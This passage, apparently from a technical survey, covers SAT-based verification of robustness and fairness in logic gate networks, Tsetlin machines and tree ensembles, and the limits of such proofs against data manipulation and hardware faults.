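Kresse and colleagues searched for each network's lowest valid threshold to within 0.05, with an eight-hour limit on the SAT solver Kissat.

The fairness searches finished for every network on four of the five tables. On the fifth, German Credit, they finished for every network with 50 or 100 gates per layer. Among the 20 larger networks, the search for gender finished for only one, and the search for ethnicity finished for none. Kresse and colleagues suspect that a larger encoded input makes a proof harder, and German Credit has the most features. The number of training records, which is smallest for German Credit, doesn't affect the difficulty.

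Every fairness query took less than 10 seconds on two example networks, one for COMPAS with 300 gates per layer and one for German Credit with 50. Queries took longest near the lowest threshold at which the fairness property holds. This is plausible, because there are many violating pairs to find well below that threshold, and the conditions are easier to contradict well above it.

The small German Credit network was fair with respect to age at every threshold, so changing the age attribute alone never changed its output. The two example networks needed a higher threshold for gender and ethnicity. Across all the tables, the threshold for ethnicity stayed about the same or fell as networks grew, but the threshold for gender did not follow this pattern.

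These proofs cover every well-formed record, including combinations of values that no person has, but they don't cover answers below the threshold. There, changing someone's ethnicity may well change the result, so a bank using such a network would need another way to handle those applications.

Even the smallest networks from Kresse and colleagues were about as accurate as the ordinary neural networks that Athavale and colleagues verified in 2024, or more accurate, except on COMPAS, which needed more than 100 gates per layer. Athavale and colleagues reported that most of their proofs took under a minute, but Kresse and colleagues sometimes needed several minutes to reproduce them and so left out a direct comparison of times. Their results therefore don't establish how much faster logic gates are to verify.

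Another earlier tool, by Biswas and Rajan (2023), did not prove any of its networks fair. It used no confidence scores, so fairness had to hold for every answer, including those close to the boundary between classes. This requirement is much harder to satisfy, so the type of network is not the only reason for the difference in results.

### Why the output layer slows the proof

Most of the formula encodes vote counting. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, Kresse and colleagues found that enlarging only the output layer increased the solving time substantially, while enlarging only the two layers before it increased the time only slightly.

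The size of the sorting networks helps explain this. The formula sorts each class's outputs in both copies to find the winners. It also sorts all the outputs of the first copy to compute the confidence. The estimates below are for two classes and assume Batcher's sorting network, with two gates per comparator.

| Gates in each layer | Gates in both copies | Gates for counting |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 128, 128 | 768 | 7,286 |
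| 256, 256, 128 | 1,280 | 7,286 |
| 128, 128, 256 | 1,024 | 19,446 |

Doubling both earlier layers adds 512 gates to the formula. Doubling the output layer adds more than 12,000.

Kresse and colleagues suggest that verification is slow because there are so many possible confidence values. With 150 outputs per class, the highest confidence below 1 is 150/151, or about 0.993, and there are thousands of other possible values. The solver must account for all these combinations of votes even though the search only determines the threshold to within 0.05. This may also be why networks with more classes were generally faster to verify, since 300 outputs provide 150 per class for two classes but only 60 per class for five.

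A developer could shrink the output layer to make proofs faster, but the classifier would be somewhat less accurate. With 150 outputs, the most accurate network in the experiment classified 82.6% of the Adult records correctly. Expanding the output layer to 300 gates raised this to 83.4%.

### Thresholds that no input reaches

Some of the proved robustness claims turned out to be vacuous, because no input gives the network enough confidence.

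In the five-bit majority vote, for example, an attacker who can flip three bits can turn even the unanimous 11111 into 11000 and change the class. The only claim left is about inputs with a confidence above 1, which don't exist.

In a logic gate network, the highest confidence can also be well below 1. If two gates in the losing class's block always have opposite values, one of them votes for that class on every input. If the winning class has 150 outputs and the losing class always gets at least 50 votes, the confidence can never exceed 0.75, so a proof for a threshold of 0.8 would cover no inputs.

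In the fairness searches that finished, Kresse and colleagues always found an input that reached the threshold. In the robustness searches on the Adult dataset, no network had such an input for ε = 4 or ε = 5. On the version with five income brackets, at least some networks did.

Requiring that at least one input exceed the confidence threshold is a weak test, because that input need not resemble a real person's record. A developer can check how useful a threshold is by running the network on the test records and counting how often its confidence exceeds the threshold. A network that is fair above a confidence of 0.9 is of little use if it exceeds 0.9 for only one applicant in a thousand.

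### Truth tables, rules and trees

Truth-table networks allow ordinary decimal weights but limit how many bits each filter reads. In *Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022), the limit is nine bits, so a program can replace each filter with a truth table of at most 512 rows, as LogicNets does with neurons. One example filter computes 10a − b + 3c − 5d and outputs 1 if the result is positive. Its truth table simplifies to a OR (c AND NOT d). A final layer adds up the evidence for each class with whole-number weights. Benamira and colleagues verified these networks on the same image tasks as Jia and Rinard, with the same input rounding. No query timed out, and queries took about half a second or less on average.

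| Images, change per pixel | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Verified accuracy of binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 98.3% | 97.1% | 91.7% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 97.4% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| Colour photographs, 2/255 | 49.2% | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Colour photographs, 8/255 | 31.1% | 23.1% | 22.6% |

The formulas are also smaller, averaging about 4,000 clauses for digits with changes of up to 0.3, compared with 21,000 for Jia and Rinard's binarized network. This is partly because the method works out which bits the attacker can affect and drops the filters that read none of them. However, the method depends on small filters. A version for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used filters with 48 inputs and reached 45.9% accuracy, but Benamira and colleagues could not verify it.

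A Tsetlin machine classifies by a vote among rules, each an AND of input bits and their opposites. Half of the rules vote for a class and half against it. Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, tested machines for handwritten digits on 200 images, with five minutes per query:

| Rules | Test accuracy | Robust to 1 flip | Robust to 3 flips | Unresolved at 3 flips | Unresolved at 5 flips |
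|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.4% | 171 | 45 | 38 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 184 | 29 | 143 | 188 |
| 2,000 | 98.3% | 184 | 5 | 193 | 200 |

The classifier uses one machine per digit and picks the digit with the highest score, but Przybysz and colleagues checked each machine separately. One machine's answer can stay the same while another digit's machine comes to score higher, so these proofs don't guarantee that the classifier will pick the same digit.

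A SAT solver was also a poor choice for the smallest budget, one flip. On film reviews encoded as 5,000 bits, one per word, the solver averaged 43 seconds per solved query for one machine and failed on two of 100 reviews. Flipping one bit gives only 5,000 changed reviews to try. That machine has 1,000 rules with about 225 conditions each, so evaluating all 5,000 reviews should take about 0.02 seconds at a billion processor-word operations a second.

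Voting ensembles of decision trees can also be written as Boolean circuits, because every test in a tree, such as whether an age is above 40, has a yes-or-no answer. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, translates the trees and their votes into clauses. Extra clauses rule out impossible combinations, such as an age above 60 but below 40. His tool checked local robustness at 10,500 test images of handwritten digits, which he describes as intractable for an earlier tool, and at more than 100,000 samples from a radiation-safety application. It can also list every violation of a fairness claim, not just the first, to show which groups a model treats differently. In a medical example, Gisolfi used proofs to choose an alarm threshold that met a safety requirement with as few false alarms as possible.

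### How large must a useful circuit be?

Logic gate networks are well suited to medical monitoring, since implants have little power available. Mommen and colleagues trained networks with 8,000 gates per layer and 138 input bits to sort heartbeats into four classes. The best network with ordinary binary inputs correctly classified 94.3% of heartbeats from patients whose data was not used in training.

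That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answers "normal" would score 89.8%. The network makes 44% fewer errors than that program, but it is less reliable on rare conditions. The version that Mommen and colleagues consider most suitable for detecting supraventricular beats, one type of arrhythmia, finds only 34% of them. A robustness proof would not help with this, because a network that misses an arrhythmia can keep missing it under every permitted change.

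Mommen and colleagues use "verified" to mean that they implemented their design on a programmable chip. A formal proof in the style of Kresse and colleagues would involve a much larger circuit. The two copies of a network with three such layers would have 48,000 gates, and counting the votes would take roughly 1.6 million more.

Local robustness would be much easier to check. There are 438,128 ways to flip at most three of 138 bits, and evaluating the network on all of them should take less than a second per heartbeat. But some features are ordinary eight-bit binary numbers, in which a change from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, so a check limited to three flips would miss even this small change.

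Photographs require far larger circuits. Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026), in *ResoLUT*, compare published networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They count the two-input gate operations needed to classify one image:

| Network | Test accuracy | Gate operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| LILogic Net | 61.0% | about 1.1 million |
| DiffLogic Net | 62.1% | about 11 million |
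| LogicTreeNet-B | 80.2% | 16 million |
| LogicTreeNet-G | 86.3% | 61 million |
| ResoLUT-8, smallest version | 90.0% | 670 million |
| ResoLUT-20, largest version | 95.7% | 25 billion |

Fojcik and colleagues report that LogicTreeNet-G remains the most accurate logic network trained from scratch. Their own ResoLUT networks start as ordinary neural networks. A program replaces one layer at a time with small lookup tables, each with four input bits, and trains the tables to reproduce that layer's output. The layers pass whole numbers to each other, so the circuits also contain many adders. The smallest version processes 189,000 images per second on a programmable chip, but a circuit that runs this fast can still be very large for a SAT solver to analyze.

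LogicTreeNet-G has 61 million gates, about 68,000 times as many as the largest network that Kresse and colleagues verified. Encoding a single copy of it would produce up to 244 million clauses, while the largest formula that Narodytska and colleagues generated for a binarized network had 12 million. Kresse and colleagues name image classification as a goal for future work.

Testing a network of this size on every input near a given photograph is feasible only if the changes are tiny. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker can move one value a single step up or down, one processor core could evaluate the network on all 6,144 changed images in about six seconds. If the attacker can change two values by one step each, there are almost 19 million more images, and the check takes about five hours per photograph.

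## What can an attacker still do after the proof?

A robustness proof covers only strings of bits and a circuit in which every gate works. An attacker can look for changes to the raw data or the physical device that the formula leaves out. Another solver query can rule out some of these changes, but others depend on facts about people, data or hardware that no formula contains.

### From bit flips back to raw values

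Suppose an encoder stores a person's income in three bits, with thresholds at 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000:

| Income | Code |
|---|---|
| Below 30,000 | 000 |
| 30,000 to 39,999 | 100 |
| 40,000 to 49,999 | 110 |
| 50,000 or more | 111 |

Raising reported income from 39,999 to 40,000 flips a bit, but raising it from 40,000 to 49,999 flips none. If one flip can change the class, an applicant just below a threshold can change it by reporting one more unit of income.

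Two bits flip only if the income crosses two thresholds, which are 10,000 apart, so a change of up to 10,000 flips at most one bit. A proof for one flip in this feature therefore covers every raw change up to 10,000. For a particular person, it can cover much larger changes. From an income of 45,000, one flip gives the bits 100 or 111, so the proof covers every income from 30,000 upwards.

A proof for k flips covers every change up to the smallest distance between a threshold and the k-th threshold after it. With the earlier account-age thresholds of 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days, a one-flip proof covers changes of up to 185 days, and a two-flip proof covers changes of up to 550 days. Because the closest thresholds determine the guarantee, adding an income threshold at 41,000 would reduce the income change that a one-flip proof covers from 10,000 to 1,000.

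A proof that limits the total number of flipped bits can miss small changes to several features at once. If someone's income, savings and age are each just below a threshold, three tiny changes flip three bits, and a proof for one flip covers no combination of those changes. Kresse and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each numerical feature. With one flip allowed per feature, their proofs cover simultaneous changes to all the numerical features, each by up to the smallest gap between that feature's thresholds.

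A solver can close this gap if the formula includes the encoder. For a single record, we only need to work out which codes the attacker can reach. An income of 44,000 that may change by 5,000 can only be encoded as 100 or 110. A budget of one flip would also allow 111, which might cause a false alarm. For claims about all pairs, the formula needs the raw incomes as binary numbers. Comparing a 17-bit number with a fixed threshold takes at most 16 gates, so the encoder adds little to the circuit.

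The program that encodes real applications may still differ from the formula, for example by treating exactly 40,000 as below the threshold. A developer can find such errors by running the program on every whole-number income up to a million. That test would not show whether a branch office enters monthly incomes instead of yearly ones.

### Changes outside the budget

In the five-bit majority vote, 11111 keeps its class under any two flips, but not under three. An attacker may be able to make three flips one at a time, going from 11111 to 11110, then 11100, then 11000. If a device compares each input only with the previous one, every step looks like a single flip.

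A solver can find the fewest flips that change the class, but not how many an attacker can afford. Some flips may also cost more than others. Suppose that in the three-bit vote, flipping a costs $60, b costs $50 and c costs $30. Changing the class of 111 takes two flips, and the cheapest pair, b and c, costs $80. Once someone has found out these prices, a solver can prove that an attacker with a budget of $79 will fail, by limiting the total cost instead of the number of flips.

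Proofs also depend on which features the formula holds fixed. Kresse and colleagues' robustness query keeps all categories the same, although a loan applicant might be able to state a different purpose for the loan. Their fairness query changes a sensitive attribute but, in their experiments, keeps all numerical features the same. Proving that the output stays the same under each change separately does not prove that it stays the same under both together. For example, if two bits are both 1, their OR stays 1 when only one bit flips but becomes 0 when both do. A solver can check the combined change, and their formula already has a setting for it.

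Which features people can change in practice is an empirical question that research on attacks often skips. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on classifiers for data tables, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 also considered both the valid form of a record and the relationships between its features.

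*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) attacks neural networks that classify table rows, including one that detects fake login pages. It searches for small changes to a few features, then uses a SAT solver to make the changed record obey rules learned from the data. A rule could, for example, exclude a web page on which all links are empty but 20% lead to other sites, since no real page has both properties.

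The program accepts rules that a small share of the training data violates. A wrong rule only hides some adversarial inputs in an attack, but in a robustness proof it would exclude real records, so the solver could return UNSAT even though an attack exists. Rules that follow from the encoding, such as those for one-hot codes, do not create this risk.

CaFA also shows how a weak attack can make a classifier look safe. An earlier study had concluded that obeying such rules makes attacks harder, because its attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same type of rules and succeeded 87.6% of the time.

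### Ill-formed codes and false records

If the developer removes the well-formedness clauses from the query, the solver also checks ill-formed codes that an attacker could write directly to the classifier's input. If the proof then fails, the developer can add a circuit that rejects ill-formed codes and have the solver verify the circuit and classifier together.

Rejection does not help when faults make almost every code ill-formed. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) encodes 14 features with 100 thresholds each, for a total of 1,400 bits. Flipping 10% of the bits at random lowered the network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, from 81% to about 47%. With 140 random flips, practically no record stays well-formed, so a proof about well-formed records would not apply, and a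 device that rejected ill-formed records would reject nearly every input. Training the network with random flips raised its balanced accuracy under these faults to about 72%, but this is a measured average, not a guarantee.

False information is harder to detect because it can be encoded as a valid input. A solver can still check whether lying could change the decision. The query fixes the features that the bank checks, lets the others take any value, and requires a different decision. If the answer is UNSAT, no false statement about the unchecked features can change the decision.

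People can also change the facts that the inputs record. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) discusses lenders that base credit scores on phone use. It cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts. For a field experiment in Kenya, the researchers built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to the data, giving them a reason to change their habits. Decision rules that accounted for how difficult such changes were performed substantially better than standard ones. With this kind of manipulation, every record is genuine, and the number of input bits that change depends on how much people are willing to change their behavior.

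Explanations make adversarial inputs easier to find. Izza and Marques-Silva show that if changing some set of k features can alter a decision, an adversarial input exists within k changes. A lender that tells a rejected applicant which features to change therefore also tells an attacker which features to try.

### Answers that are robust but wrong

Suppose the five-bit vote decides whether to stop a machine. Four of the bits come from sensors and the fifth from an emergency button. The machine should stop whenever someone presses the button, whatever the sensors report.

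At 00000, the vote returns 0 and the machine keeps running. This input is locally robust for k = 2. The proof also covers 00001, where someone has pressed the button, so it correctly guarantees that pressing the button alone will not stop the machine.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found the same problem in a network for handwritten digits. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the researchers altered test images to look like other digits and asked people to label them. The network's labels matched people's labels on 60% of the images altered by a program, but on only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. In most of the hand-altered images, people saw a new digit and the network still returned the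 old one.

The certificate was valid, but the permitted change was large enough to turn one digit into another. A smaller limit would avoid some of these errors, but would also exclude larger changes that do not affect the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that avoids both problems is as hard as solving the original classification task. Under such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs of its own true class than to any input of another, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything correctly by picking the nearest example.

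Even when the five-bit vote is the correct rule, the Hamming distance between two inputs doesn't reliably show whether they share a class. The input 11100 is two flips from 11111, which has the same class, but only one flip from 11000, which has the other class.

A solver can check any part of the correct answer that someone can write as a rule. For the machine, the query requires the fifth bit, which is the button, to be 1 and the output to be 0, and 00001 satisfies it. If the developer adds an OR gate that combines the vote with the button, the query becomes UNSAT. But there is no formula for which digit someone meant to write or whether a borrower will repay a loan. For such tasks, a developer can only compare the classifier's answers with examples whose correct labels are known.

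### Faults in the chip

Even if the netlist matches the trained classifier exactly, the chip can still develop faults while running. Radiation can flip stored bits, and attackers can cause faults on purpose. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) studies electromagnetic pulses aimed at a commercial neural-network device. It also describes how Breier and colleagues used a laser to disturb a neural network on a microcontroller. They later showed that similar faults can reveal a network's parameters.

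An attacker can also use cheaper methods, such as tampering with the chip's clock. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* explains that a clock signal that arrives too early can make a chip store a result before the gates have finished computing it. A formula that describes only the final value of each gate does not cover this kind of attack.

Some programmable chips store each gate's truth table in memory, so one flipped bit can turn a gate into a different one. The last gate of the three-bit vote is an OR, with the truth table 0111. If the final 1 becomes 0, the gate becomes an XOR. Both of its inputs are 1 only when a, b and c are all 1, so the vote now returns 0 for 111 and is still correct for the other seven inputs. The fault-free circuit was locally robust at 111 for k = 1, but this single memory fault changes the class of 111 without any change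 to the input.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, measured how such faults affect accuracy. They trained networks of lookup tables (gates with several inputs and a stored truth table) on images of digits and clothing, spoken keywords and machine sounds. They then flipped each stored bit independently with the same probability, and ran about 100 trials at each probability they tested.

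| Stored bits flipped | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | down to guessing |

Convolutional networks with floating-point weights had fallen to chance accuracy by the time 1% of their bits were flipped, and binarized ones failed at slightly higher rates. Part of the reason is that a flipped bit in a six-input table affects only one of 64 input combinations, while a flipped weight can affect every input that uses it. Two-input gates are less protected than larger tables, since each stored bit determines the output for one combination in four. The networks compared also differ in structure, though, and Bacellar and colleagues found in separate tests that depth and width make networks more fragile.

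These averages are encouraging for random faults, but they are of little use for judging what an attacker could do by choosing which bit to flip. In the three-bit vote, the worst single fault affects one of the inputs that were hardest to attack. Bacellar and colleagues also caution that real faults can occur in groups, such as when a whole line of memory fails, which their model does not cover.

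A solver can search for the worst fault using the extra control inputs described earlier, one for each gate or stored bit. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* covers faults that force a gate's output to 0, force it to 1 or invert it. The method settled 46 of 48 tasks in under three minutes each, on circuits with 925 to 40,184 gates, and the other two in about half an hour. An earlier tool based on decision diagrams failed to settle 23 of the tasks within 24 hours each. The tests used encryption circuits with built-in protection against faults, so the times may not carry over to classifiers.

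For small classifiers, enumeration is often enough. A classifier with 64 input bits, a flip budget of 3 and one inverted gate among 300 gives 13 million combinations. At the rate assumed earlier, one processor core evaluates them in less than a tenth of a second. With two inverted gates, the evaluation takes about nine seconds.

Similar checks exist for quantized neural networks, where flipping one bit can turn a stored weight of 85 into −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a weight with the range of values that flips can produce and computes bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose, it uses an exact solver. On eight-bit networks for handwritten digits, the bounds alone proved that a single flip was harmless for about 99% of the tested parameters when the image stayed fixed, and for about 96% when the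 pixels could also change slightly. The developer can then protect only the remaining parameters, but an attacker can use the same tool to decide which ones to target.

If the fault query finds a violation, the developer can build three copies of the classifier and take a majority vote of their answers. A single fault in a copy then cannot change the result, but a fault in the final vote still can. The encryption study usually exempts such error-correcting parts from attack. Tests on the actual chip are needed to determine whether an attacker can reach those parts and how many faults one pulse causes.

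Some designs deliberately allow stored truth tables to be changed. Radiation gradually alters the sensors in a particle detector, so Bileska and colleagues keep the tables of selected gates in small registers that operators can rewrite after retraining. Anyone else who can write to those registers can replace the classifier. Even a legitimate update creates a new function, which needs its own proof before the detector uses it.
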